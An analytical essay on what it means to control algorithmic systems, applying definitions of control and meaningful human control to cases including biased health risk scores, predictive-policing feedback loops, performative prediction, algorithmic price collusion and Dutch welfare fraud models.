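In *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), Chin, Chiodo and colleagues found that people who warn about losing control of AI seldom say what control is. They define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. Under this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does, and an honest lottery player does not control whether they win, because they cannot win reliably.

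Chin and colleagues distinguish the entity, which sets a goal, from the system it uses to achieve the goal. An entity can be a person, a company or a looser group, and it can be part of its own system. For instance, a teacher sets goals for a class and is also one of the means of reaching them. The entity must meet four requirements to be in control.

It must be able to set goals and to reset them when they fail or stop being worthwhile. Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top and strategic, tactical and operational goals below. A retailer might change its products to stay profitable, or give up the larger goal of having physical shops. In the benefits office, managers who could move the threshold but not change the model's proxy objective could reset only a low-level goal.

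The system also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. A thermostat measures the temperature, determines whether the room is too cold, turns on the heating if it is, then measures again. The office is weak at the sensing stage. If it investigates only the 200 flagged files, managers learn nothing about wrongful payments among the other 800. They would also have to check a sample of those to find out whether the flags were working.

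The third requirement is enough variety of response, an idea from Ashby's work on cybernetics in the 1950s. A heater that is too weak for a blizzard fails this requirement, and so does a thermostat that takes one reading a year. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system could do from what it will actually do. A powerful heater may still leave the room cold if someone has capped it at half power. Likewise, if an office allows its caseworkers to override flags but gives them no time to read the files, it has only one response in practice.

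Finally, the goals within the system must be sufficiently aligned. A delivery company depends on drivers who have goals of their own, such as finishing on time or earning a bonus. They do not need to share all the company's goals, but their own must not conflict with them. Chin and colleagues point out that alignment often reduces variety, because rules that keep people working towards the same goal also limit how they can respond to the unexpected. Banning overrides would make an office's caseworkers more consistent, but the office would lose their ability to catch unusual mistakes.

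### Control by whom, and at what level?

Chin and colleagues hold that it makes no sense to ask whether a process is under control without saying who is supposed to control it and at what level, because different entities have different goals and means of achieving them. For example, a delivery company can get its parcels delivered without controlling how each driver steers, while the driver has no control over the company's expansion plans.

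They express this as a function, *f*(*g*, *s*), of a goal *g* and a system *s*. Its value is "yes" if the goal is plausible and the system has a high chance of achieving it, and "no" otherwise. An entity is in control of a goal if some system available to it makes the value "yes". An entity can therefore control one goal and not another, even if one is a sub-goal of the other.

A caseworker with enough time may therefore control the decision on a single file but not which 200 files the software flags. The managers may control the total number of wrongful payments but not whether the office treats a particular applicant correctly. The managers may keep their influence even if the caseworkers lose theirs. Meaningful human control also requires someone to specify whose reasons matter, but its conditions are used to judge whether a system is under control, whereas Chin and colleagues' definition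 is used to judge whether a person or group has control.

### Where the standards disagree

A process often fails both standards because of the same fault. Suppose the office's model mostly flags people who applied on paper, because paper forms contain more clerical errors and past investigators recorded every error, even harmless ones. The flagged cases contain many errors but few wrongful payments. Tracking fails for the same reason as in the example of the wolves and the snow. By Chin and colleagues' definition, the managers control the number of errors found but not the higher goal of preventing wrongful payments, because the proxy objective does not align with that goal.

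Now suppose the office buys better software and the managers set a goal of no more than 20 wrongful payments per 1,000 applications. Every month they check a random sample of all decisions, and they adjust the threshold when the estimated rate of wrongful payments rises. The office comfortably meets the goal for two years. The supplier's developers know they never tested the software on self-employed applicants, but they consider its use the office's business. The managers accept responsibility for the results but believe the software works for everyone.

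Ten of every 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and usually about 8 of the other 990 are wrongly paid. Even if the office wrongly paid all ten self-employed applicants, the total would be about 18, which is still within the goal. The managers therefore control that goal under Chin and colleagues' definition. But tracing fails because the developers understand the system while the managers are responsible for it, as with the programmers and commanders. None of Chin and colleagues' four requirements would reveal this. Chin and colleagues say that a decision-maker needs a good model of its environment, but they do not require anyone to both understand the system and be answerable for it.

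Chin and colleagues could reply that the managers lack control over a different goal, that of deciding every self-employed person's application correctly. That is true, but an auditor would notice this lack of control only if someone had set that goal. Tracing fails whatever goals the managers set. Tracing seems to give the better verdict for a public office, because a self-employed person who loses a benefit is owed an explanation from someone who understands the decision, and the office's good monthly total does not provide one.

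A process may also meet the tracking and tracing conditions when its managers are not in control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Suppose the law requires payment within four weeks and the investigators can finish only 120 of the 200 flagged files in that time. The managers understand the software and its limits, take responsibility for the backlog, and have the software put people in hardship first in line for payment. The process plausibly meets both conditions, but the managers are not in control of the goal of investigating every flagged file before payment, because the office lacks the capacity. By Chin and colleagues' definition, they would regain control if they lowered the goal to 120 files.

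### Whose reasons count?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons belong to humans and are relevant in the circumstances. They accept that if a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, and the weapon does what the commander wants, it is under meaningful human control. Managers who set out to frighten people entitled to benefits away from claiming them could also meet this standard, if the software served this purpose and the managers understood what it was doing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that meaningful human control is necessary for a system to be morally good, but not sufficient.

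Deciding whose reasons are "relevant" still requires a moral judgement. If the legislature's reasons are the relevant ones, the managers' scheme fails the tracking condition, because the legislature wanted entitled people to be paid. Two auditors could therefore agree about everything the software does but disagree about whether it meets the condition. Naming an entity, as Chin and colleagues require, makes this choice explicit but does not settle whose goals should prevail.

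Kozlovski raises the further problem that reasons do not always favour one option. Suppose there is time to investigate only one of two remaining files. One involves a large single payment, and the other a small payment that may continue for years. If the managers' reasons do not rank the two files, software that picks either is consistent with those reasons, but something the managers never considered determines which one it picks. The managers could choose a tie-breaking rule, such as a lottery, so that a person would at least have decided how to break the tie.

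### Can anyone verify tracking?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system should respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". But tracking depends on what would happen in more situations than anyone can test. The wolf classifier passed ordinary tests because the test pictures had the same pattern of backgrounds as the training pictures, so someone had to think of the snow to discover that the classifier relied on it.

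The office could run a similar check by changing one irrelevant detail in each of the 200 flagged files, such as whether the person applied on paper. If 60 flags disappeared, the office would know that those flags had depended on something that was no reason to investigate, which is a failure of tracking. If none disappeared, the office would have ruled out only that detail, and only for those files, so tests like this cannot prove that a system tracks.

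Testing whether the process responds when people's reasons change is even harder. If the managers decide tomorrow that clerical errors no longer matter, the model will keep flagging them until the developers replace it, perhaps in six months. Whether that is fast enough depends on a threshold that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave people to set for each purpose.

Tracing has a similar gap. Kozlovski asks whether "understanding" a system means knowing how it usually behaves or having expert knowledge of its inner logic. Hardly anyone could meet the stricter reading for a complex learned model, but a short training course might be enough for the looser one. Calvert reports that he and colleagues have proposed a score for tracing in automated driving, based on how much control each person involved can exert. A score still depends on which reading its designers chose.

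### Does "in control" become too broad?

Chin and colleagues apply their definition broadly. They count the whole field of mathematics as an entity with goals, which nobody formally set and which they infer from how mathematicians behave. They also let whoever sets a goal decide what counts as plausible and reliable. Watson and Brezovec argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that shaping a system's conditions so that it tends towards a desired result is a form of control.

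This answer is reasonable, but its breadth gives organisations an easy excuse. Managers who had failed to prevent wrongful payments could point out that the office issued 1,000 decisions a month, say that was their goal, and claim to have been in control all along. Meaningful human control is open to the same abuse, because when the relevant people include operators, developers, regulators and society, somebody's reasons will usually match what the system did. Calvert, however, regards this breadth as a strength.

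An auditor can prevent this by having the office specify the people, the goal and the required reliability before looking at the results. For example, the managers might claim that they keep wrongful payments at or below 20 per 1,000 applications in at least eleven months of the year. They might also name the person who understands the software and is accountable for it. The auditor could then check the monthly figures and interview that person.

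## How can a learning system produce results that nobody chose?

Even if managers state their goals in advance and name an accountable person, their software may do something else. A learning system can, without being instructed to, rank one group of patients too low, send every inspector to the same district, help cause the loan defaults it predicts, or keep prices high. Each result depends on choices people made, even if nobody chose the result itself.

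People who say "nobody chose this" may mean different things. A result is unintended if none of the people who designed or ran the process aimed at it, and unforeseen if none of them expected it. It is tolerated if somebody who could have changed it knew about it and left it alone. An unintended result can still be foreseen, as when a doctor prescribes a drug knowing that it will make the patient drowsy. A result can also begin as unforeseen and become tolerated once someone reports it. Researchers usually examine the software and its data without asking the developers what they expected, so conclusions about what people foresaw are partly guesswork.

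### Predicting cost instead of illness

Many health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give extra care to patients with complex medical needs. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains that these programmes have limited capacity, so health systems use risk scores to find the patients who would benefit most. The software that produces the scores often predicts the cost of a patient's care. Cost is a convenient proxy objective because sick people tend to need expensive care and billing records already exist.

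Obermeyer and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a commercial algorithm of this kind, which affected millions of patients in the United States. They found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. They calculated that removing this disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving additional help from 17.7 to 46.5.

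Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees specialists regularly, and her care will cost $10,000 next year. The other has trouble getting appointments, so his will cost $7,000. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will rank her above him, and if the programme has room only for patients with predicted costs above $8,000, he will not get in. Obermeyer and colleagues found this pattern across groups. Because Black patients had less access to care, health systems spent less on them than on equally ill White patients.

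The model did what its developers had trained it to do. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* notes that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients, so a developer who compared its predictions with the bills would have found nothing wrong. The fault was in the label, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. Collecting more bills would not have helped, because a model that predicts spending more accurately also reproduces the inequality in spending more accurately.

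The 2019 findings come from one algorithm at one academic medical centre, and *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that they may not apply to other implementations. The size of the gap could well differ elsewhere, but the same problem will arise to some degree wherever people with equal needs have unequal access to care and a model ranks them by cost.

The result was almost certainly unintended, because the programmes exist to help the sickest patients. It was probably also unforeseen. *AI health literacy* suggests that data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access would affect a score based on cost, that compliance teams may not have known how to audit it for disparities, and that clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect past undertreatment. These are conjectures, but somebody could have foreseen the problem,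 because unequal access to health care was well known and hospitals have the records needed to check whether patients with the same score are equally ill. A health system that knows about the 2019 findings and still ranks patients by cost without making this check is tolerating the risk.

A different choice of label would have prevented the result. Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected algorithm whose predictions were fairer and more accurate. In 2025, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating* tested AEquity, a method for choosing between labels before anyone uses a model on patients. Using a balanced sample of 1,024 Black and White patients, about 3% of the available data, the researchers compared three possible labels: total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions. They report that a sample this small is enough to identify the label that least distorts the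 comparison between groups. Somebody still has to propose a better label and decide which groups to compare, so the method would not find a disparity that nobody thought to look for.

### Checking where the records are

A model can also go wrong when its label is sound, if the institution collects data only where the model tells it to look.

Suppose the benefits office covers two districts, north and south, and inspectors check 100 claims in each round. In both districts, 10% of claims are fraudulent. Past inspectors happened to record 11 cases of fraud in the north and 9 in the south.

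If the office sends all 100 checks to the north, the district with more recorded cases, inspectors find about 10 frauds there, and the recorded count becomes 21 to 9. The north's lead has grown, so it gets the next 100 checks too. After ten rounds, the count is about 111 to 9. Anyone reading the records would think the north had twelve times as much fraud, although the only real difference was two cases that past inspectors had found by chance.

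Dividing the checks in proportion to the records seems more cautious, but on average it does not correct the office's starting error at all. The north gets 55 checks and the south 45, which find about 5.5 and 4.5 frauds. This brings the records to 16.5 and 13.5, still a split of 55 to 45. After ten rounds and 1,000 checks, the records are about 66 and 54, which is the same split.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues analysed this process with a standard urn model from probability theory. The urn contains red and black balls, which stand for recorded incidents in two areas. Each day someone draws a ball to decide where to send a police officer, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. When the two areas have the same crime rate, the long-run share of red balls is a random draw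 from a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers of red and black balls.

This distribution has a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points for an urn that starts with 11 balls of one colour and 9 of the other. If the benefits office made its checks one at a time in this way, the south would have about a one-in-three chance of ending up with the larger share. Chance can move the split in either direction, but nothing in the process corrects it towards the correct 50:50.

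The outcome is more extreme when the areas differ slightly. Ensign and colleagues define the goal as matching each area's share of police to its share of crime. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the second area should get about 52% of visits, but in their model it eventually gets all of them. A visit there is slightly more likely to add a ball, each new ball makes further visits there more likely, and nothing counteracts this growing imbalance.

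Ensign and colleagues wrote about PredPol, a program that Los Angeles and other US cities used to decide where to send police. It is based on the assumption that a crime, like an earthquake, makes others nearby more likely for a while. PredPol learns from incidents that officers discover or residents report, so it predicts where incidents will be recorded, which may differ from where crimes happen. Lum and Isaac had already simulated its use against drug crime in Oakland, California, in 2016 and found that it kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

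Using the same data, Ensign and colleagues compared the two regions of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, 609 and 379. Public-health surveys implied about 3.69 and 2.82 incidents of drug use a day, so the first region should have received 56.7% of the police. In 1,000 simulations of 1,000 days each, the urn model ended up sending all the police there. Giving residents' reports the same weight as officers' discoveries reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The researchers also ran PredPol's own prediction model through a simulated year 300 times. Its allocations varied widely between runs and did not settle at the right proportions.

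They propose discarding some of the data. If police go to one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the program discards 90% of the incidents they discover in the first area and 10% of those in the second. The benefits office would keep 45% of the 5.5 frauds from the north and 55% of the 4.5 from the south, or about 2.5 from each. Every round would then add equally to both records, and the early lead would gradually stop mattering. In the simulations, this filter brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the correct shares without changing PredPol's internal workings.

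The filter does not help an office that sends all 100 checks to the north, because the office gets no new information about the south. It would have to choose some of its checks at random. If it made ten random checks a round, five in each district, then after ten rounds it would expect to have found about 5 frauds in 50 checks in each district. Its managers could then see that the rates were similar, although 50 checks would be too few to rule out a modest difference.

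These findings come from mathematics and simulation, so they do not show what PredPol did in any particular city. Ensign and colleagues also assume that residents report crimes, and officers discover them, in proportion to how often they happen. They acknowledge considerable evidence that crime reporting is skewed, and if it is, the filter may not work.

PredPol's users wanted to send police where crime was. They did not intend to concentrate them too heavily in one place, and early users may not have foreseen it. That excuse became weaker after the research of 2016 and 2017. A police department that knows about this research and still retrains the system on its own discoveries without correction is tolerating the risk. Either the managers who allocate the checks or the developers who choose the training records could prevent the runaway effect, but an individual officer or inspector could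 not, because it can happen even when everything they record is true.

### Predictions that change what they predict

The urn model assumes that crime stays the same wherever the police go. But patrols may deter some crime, and then the prediction affects what it was meant to predict. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. One of their examples is a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default, so it charges a higher interest rate, which makes the loan harder to repay.

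Suppose 10 out of every 100 borrowers would default at the bank's standard rate. The bank charges more when its model predicts more defaults, and the higher rates raise the actual number to 10 plus half the prediction. The first model, trained on old loans, predicts 10. The bank raises its rates and 15 borrowers default. It retrains the model on these results, and the new model predicts 15, which leads to 17.5 defaults. The next round gives 18.75. The number settles at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

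By then the model's prediction is exactly right, and retraining it again changes nothing. An auditor who only compared predictions with outcomes would give the model a perfect score, but half of the defaults would not have happened if the bank had kept to its standard rate. Nobody at the bank chose 20 as a target, and the figure appears nowhere in the software.

Perdomo and colleagues describe the general case. They write θ for a model's parameters, *D*(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model, and ℓ for the loss, a measure of its prediction error. Repeated retraining, which they call repeated risk minimisation, means choosing each new model to have the lowest expected loss on the data that the previous model produced:

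θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θₜ)

A model is at a stable point if it already has the lowest expected loss on the data that its own use produces, so that retraining gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε limits how much the data can shift when the model changes by a given amount. The number γ measures how strongly the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. In the bank example, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are equal, so retraining settles if ε is less than 1, and there ε is one half. If each predicted default led to one and a half actual ones, the numbers would go from 10 to 25, 47.5 and 81, and the next prediction would be that everyone defaults.

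Retraining can also make a model's predictions alternate forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts one half or more, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Something similar could happen if claimants in a district cheated only when they expected no checks. When the office's model predicts fraud, the office checks everyone, so nobody cheats. The retrained model then predicts no fraud, so the office stops checking and everybody cheats. The predictions alternate between 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

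Later research has examined when retraining settles and how quickly. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is guaranteed only if all the assumptions hold, and that even then a model only gets closer and closer to the stable point. In practice, developers stop retraining when the updates become small enough. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, found that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one reaches a stable point in a broader class of problems.

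But a stable point may not be a good outcome for anyone. It may not even be the model with the least prediction error once the model's own influence is counted, which Perdomo and colleagues call the performative optimum. In one version of their biased-coin example, people belong to two groups, and without any predictions an event would happen to 70% of one group and 30% of the other. Each prediction makes the outcome it favors slightly more likely. With one choice of numbers, retraining settles on predictions of 75% and 25%, which are correct. The optimum predicts about 83% and 17%, and the true rates become about 77% and 23%. Its predictions don't match the true rates, yet its expected squared error is slightly lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it has pushed the two groups further apart, which makes individual outcomes easier to guess.

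Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable points and optima lie close together when the data respond weakly to the model and the loss meets certain conditions. This is reassuring for someone who cares about prediction error, but it doesn't show whether the bank's borrowers would be better off with 10 defaults than with 20.

The study's experiment used credit records for 18,357 people. Perdomo and colleagues assumed that applicants could adjust three of the ten recorded features, such as their number of open credit lines, to get a better score. Retraining settled on a stable model within a few rounds when applicants could change these features only a little, but failed to settle when they could change them a lot. The records were real, but the researchers simulated the applicants' reactions and assumed that these changes did not affect anyone's chance of defaulting. The experiment therefore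 supports the mathematics of retraining but does not show how often a bank's predictions cause defaults.

The hypothetical bank would want its interest rates to cover its risks and would not intend the additional defaults. They would also be easy to miss, because developers commonly treat a drop in accuracy as a sign that the world has changed and retrain the model, which removes the errors that might have made them suspicious. But any lender can foresee that higher payments are harder to make, and one that earns enough from high rates may tolerate the defaults.

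The bank's response to a prediction matters most here. When the predicted risk is high, the bank could lend less without raising the rate. It could also measure how much harm higher rates do by charging a random group of borrowers the standard rate regardless of their scores. If 10 in 100 of them defaulted and 20 in 100 of the other borrowers did, the managers would know that the higher rates caused the difference.

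### Pricing algorithms that punish price cuts

In the bank example, one model affects people who react to it. When several firms use learning software in the same market, each program also learns from what the others do.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built simple pricing algorithms and had them compete in a simulated market. In the basic set-up, two firms sell similar products, and each algorithm chooses one of 15 prices in every period. It remembers only the two prices from the period before. It keeps a table that gives an estimated long-run value to each possible price in each situation, which makes 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, it updates one of them:

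new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimated value in the next situation)

In this method, called Q-learning, the learning rate α determines how much weight the new experience gets, and δ determines how much future profits count. The algorithms explore at first by choosing prices at random, then increasingly choose the price with the highest estimated value. Nobody told them to cooperate, they started with no information about the market, and they could communicate only through their prices.

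For each combination of settings, Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions and measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The average gain was between 70% and 90%, depending on the settings. If the competitive profit were 100 and the monopoly profit 200, the firms would earn between 170 and 190.

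Economists generally call high prices collusive only when firms reward each other for high prices and punish each other for low ones. An algorithm may also charge a high price because it has failed to discover that a lower one would earn more. To test for collusion, Calvano and colleagues waited until the algorithms had settled, then forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price too. In sessions where both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival typically dropped to about 1.54, however large the original cut had been. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the firm that cut first lost more from the cut than it gained.

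They also removed the conditions that punishment depends on. The average gain fell to 16% when the algorithms gave future profits little weight (δ = 0.35), and it was also modest when they had no memory of past prices. Up to about 12 percentage points of any gain could come from having only 15 prices to choose from, so these results are close to ordinary competition. Together with the forced price cuts, these findings are good evidence that the algorithms had learned a strategy for keeping prices high.

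Collusion was weaker in markets with more firms but did not disappear. The average gain fell from 85% with two firms to 64% with three and 56% with four. When one firm entered and left at random, the average gain fell below 60%.

The main reason to doubt that this would happen in a real market is that the algorithms took so long to settle. With mid-range settings, they needed an average of 850,000 periods, or more than a year and a half at one price change a minute. Calvano and colleagues deliberately chose an algorithm that learns slowly, and they report that prices start rising long before the algorithms settle. But they present their results as a proof of concept and regard the question of speed as open.

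### Fuel prices in Germany

German petrol stations provided the first large test outside the laboratory. Germany requires them to disclose their prices, so researchers and pricing software can track what every station charges. According to *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023), software that learns from past prices and sales became widely available to stations in 2017, and its suppliers said that most customers let it run without human intervention.

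The two economists and their co-authors did not know which stations had bought the software, so they looked for sudden changes in behaviour. They measured how often a station changed its price each day and how quickly it reacted to competitors, oil prices and the weather. They classed a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017.

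Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because an owner keen to raise profits might buy the software but have increased prices even without it. The researchers therefore estimated the software's effect using the share of a brand's stations that had adopted it, which they took as a sign of whether the brand's headquarters supported adoption. This works only if headquarters did not change its pricing in other ways at the same time.

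*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) reports that adopting algorithmic pricing raised fuel stations' margins by about 15%, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted. Clark and Ershov put the increase in those fully adopting markets at almost 40%, relative to markets where no station had adopted. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, that would be nearly 4 cents. An earlier working paper by Assad gave lower estimates: 9% for adoption in general and 28% for two-station markets where both adopted. Both versions show the same pattern, but the difference between their estimates is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact percentages.

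Weaker competition explains the higher margins better than more accurate demand predictions, which should also have raised margins at stations without competitors. In markets where every station used the software, stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishments in the simulations, although stations in a competitive market also match price cuts.

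It is still unclear how competition weakened. The algorithms may have learned separately to avoid price cuts, or competing stations may have bought the same program from one supplier, and that supplier could then coordinate their prices. Clark and Ershov could not tell which, because nobody publishes which software stations use. They know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the companies involved.

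"Tolerated" may be the best description of what happened at the fuel stations. The owners bought the software to increase profits, so the higher margins were hardly an accident, even if they never intended to coordinate with competitors. The estimated increase was also similar to what software developers claimed to have achieved elsewhere. An owner who gets the advertised result has little reason to ask how the software achieved it.

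The law gave them little reason to ask either. Clark and Ershov wrote in 2023 that competition authorities generally look for explicit communication between firms, so a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rose as a result. In the court cases they describe, by contrast, plaintiffs claimed that competitors had coordinated by using the same software. More than 20 such lawsuits were filed in the United States in 2022 and 2023 against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, and a similar case accused Las Vegas hotel operators. If the plaintiffs were right, people could have prevented the coordination by choosing different suppliers or by forbidding a supplier to pool their data.

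A firm could prevent its algorithm from punishing competitors' price cuts by not giving it their past prices. But Calvano and colleagues cite research suggesting that this could backfire. A program that ignores competitors altogether may underestimate how many customers it would lose by charging more, and set high prices by mistake.

Some economists have proposed that authorities inspect pricing rules directly, since software, unlike a human manager, has its rules written down. But Calvano and colleagues had complete access to their algorithms' strategies and still found them hard to describe, because they were complicated and varied between sessions. They learned more by forcing a price cut than by reading the tables. Clark and Ershov suggest that regulators similarly use simulated scenarios to test an algorithm before firms use it. A firm could also run such a test itself before letting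 an algorithm set its prices.

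## What do cases from public administration show?

Dutch public bodies have used models much like the benefits office's, and some of the people these bodies investigated lost their benefits or fell deep into debt. The software was never the only possible cause, because legislators and managers had decided what should happen to the people it selected, and staff also selected people without it. Finding out what a model contributed requires separating the patterns it learned from the rules that people wrote, which is much easier in some cases than in others.

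### The childcare benefits model

The Dutch government pays part of the cost of day care for parents who work or study. The tax authorities run the scheme, and they pay in advance and calculate the final amount afterwards, so some parents have to return money even when nobody has done anything wrong. In 2013 the authorities adopted a risk classification model to find applications likely to be inaccurate. Amnesty International's report *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) uses parliamentary documents and a 2020 investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority to reconstruct how the model worked.

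Developers built the model by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. It contained several dozen risk factors, including whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. An application received one or more points for each factor it matched, depending on the factor's weight, and the points added up to a risk score. The model also had self-learning elements. Amnesty defines self-learning as the ability to change with experience without programmers specifying the changes. That definition could cover periodic retraining as well as continuous learning.

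The authorities automatically approved applications with low scores and sent those with the highest scores to a civil servant, who was not told why the model had scored them highly. Such a reviewer can look for mistakes in the file but cannot judge whether the suspicion was justified. The reviewer could still label the applicant a fraudster for any error, however small.

The authorities also suspended payments as soon as an applicant was selected, so parents lost money before anyone had found a mistake. The model determined which parents this happened to, but the suspension was policy. The authorities could have used the same scores and kept paying during the review.

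### What happened to the people it selected

The penalties came from rules that people had written. If parents forgot to sign the contract with their childcare provider or paid their own share of the costs late, the authorities could reclaim everything the family had received and stop all future payments.

Suppose two families each spend €12,000 a year on day care. The scheme reimbursed up to 96% of costs for low-income parents and 33.3% for high-income parents, so the poorer family could receive €11,520 and the richer one about €4,000. If both forget to sign the contract, the poorer family owes almost three times as much for the same mistake.

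The authorities applied a further rule to people they had labelled as fraudsters. If these people had received more than €10,000 in a year, or had to pay back more than €3,000 in total, the authorities added a label of "deliberate intent or gross negligence" by default, without checking. Parents with this label could not repay in instalments. Both families in the example owe more than €3,000, so either would have lost the right to a payment plan if labelled as fraudsters. Amnesty, citing the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal, reports that officials used the €3,000 threshold only to process thousands of requests for payment plans more quickly.

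The tax authorities also had to show that their data-driven fraud detection was efficient by seizing enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover its costs. Amnesty calls this a perverse incentive, because recovering the full amount from a family over a missing signature counted as a success.

The Data Protection Authority found that civil servants also looked for suspects themselves, searching their databases by nationality when they suspected organised fraud. An alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality led them to investigate all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. The risk model had no part in that choice and could not have singled out Ghanaians, because it recorded only whether someone was Dutch.

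### Would it have happened without the model?

There is a good case that law and policy would have caused most of the harm even without the model. The government began enforcing the rules more harshly in 2011, two years before the model came into use. A family that owed €11,520 over a signature would have owed it however officials found the file. The parliamentary committee, which reported in December 2020 and called the injustice unprecedented, investigated government policy on childcare benefit fraud as a whole. Amnesty lists harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ignored warnings among the causes of the scandal. It does not argue that the discriminatory practices it describes caused all the harm, and it calls the model a "small but important" part of the affair.

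This argument explains how badly the authorities treated the families they investigated, but not which families those were. The recovery rules could harm only people whose files somebody opened. If the authorities had picked the same number of applications at random, they would have harmed different people, and perhaps fewer of them, because the model selected files that resembled earlier ones that contained mistakes. After the parliamentary report, the cabinet admitted that parents with a foreign or second nationality had been more likely to be investigated. But civil servants were also selecting people by nationality, so this does not show how much of the difference the model caused.

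In its work on Rotterdam, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports wrote that the extent of the model's role "remains unclear", but *The Limits of Ethical AI*, also by the newsroom, gives an algorithm "a leading role" in the scandal. The more cautious description fits the evidence better.

Amnesty's main charge is discrimination. It regards the citizenship factor as racial profiling and as evidence that whoever designed or used the model thought foreigners more likely to cheat. The government replied that taking citizenship into account did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty was right to reject this, because asking whether someone is Dutch sorts people by nationality even if it treats all other nationalities alike. However, the dispute is about an input that people chose, and the model could have learned only how many points to give it.

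In a separate summary, Amnesty International goes further, saying that the self-learning mechanism reproduced the bias in the model's design and created a "discriminatory loop" in which the model flagged non-Dutch applicants more often than Dutch ones. A feedback loop is plausible if the results of past investigations went back into the training data. Confirming it would require knowing the weight the model gave to citizenship before and after each retraining.

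A process can produce unequal results without machine learning. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) concerns a simple rule-based profile that the Dutch education agency used from 2012 to 2023 to check student grants. The profile also contributed to indirect discrimination, where a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a particular group.

### Taking Rotterdam's model apart

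Amnesty had to reconstruct the childcare model from documents. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the model itself and ran it.

From 2017 to 2021, the city used machine learning to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules. Each year it investigated those with the highest scores, 1,000 people on average. The model had 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Developers retrained it every year on data about people the city had already investigated, using a label that covered both innocent mistakes and deliberate fraud. The model consisted of 500 decision trees, each a short series of questions about a person, and each tree corrected errors left by the earlier ones.

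Lighthouse Reports spent almost two years obtaining the material through public records requests. Rotterdam handed over the code and the trained model but refused to release the training data for privacy reasons. It then sent charts summarising the data and accidentally left the underlying records, without names, in the file's code.

The journalists tested each input in two ways. First, they compared the scores of real groups in the data, such as men and women. Then they made two copies of the whole dataset that differed only in that input, for example by making everyone a man in one copy and a woman in the other, and ran both through the model. They counted how many people in each copy scored above the threshold for the top 10% of the original data. Because the copies are otherwise identical, any gap must come from the model's use of that input.

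The two tests could give quite different results. Parents appeared in the high-risk group almost 1.7 times as often as their share of the data would suggest. When the journalists changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09, so most of the effect came from other things that tend to go with having children, such as having been in a relationship. When they changed only gender, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be above the threshold. When they changed all the variables on Dutch proficiency, people who struggled with the language were 2.22 times as likely as proficient speakers to be flagged. When they changed several characteristics together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged.

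This is direct evidence of learned behaviour, because nobody in Rotterdam wrote a rule that speaking poor Dutch should double a person's chance of investigation. People did, however, give the model about 20 language variables, which the city later concluded were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background. The city's code included a script for checking whether certain groups were over-represented, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Rotterdam suspended the model in 2021, after similar internal tests found bias that staff could not remove.

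Some of what the model learned may have come from earlier human choices about whom to investigate. The training data included people the city had checked at random, people it had investigated because of anonymous tips, and people it had investigated as part of a "theme", such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. If tips uncovered more violations than theme investigations did, and more of the tips were about women, the model would learn to associate women with violations even if men and women broke the rules equally often. The data also contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880. Age was still the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores.

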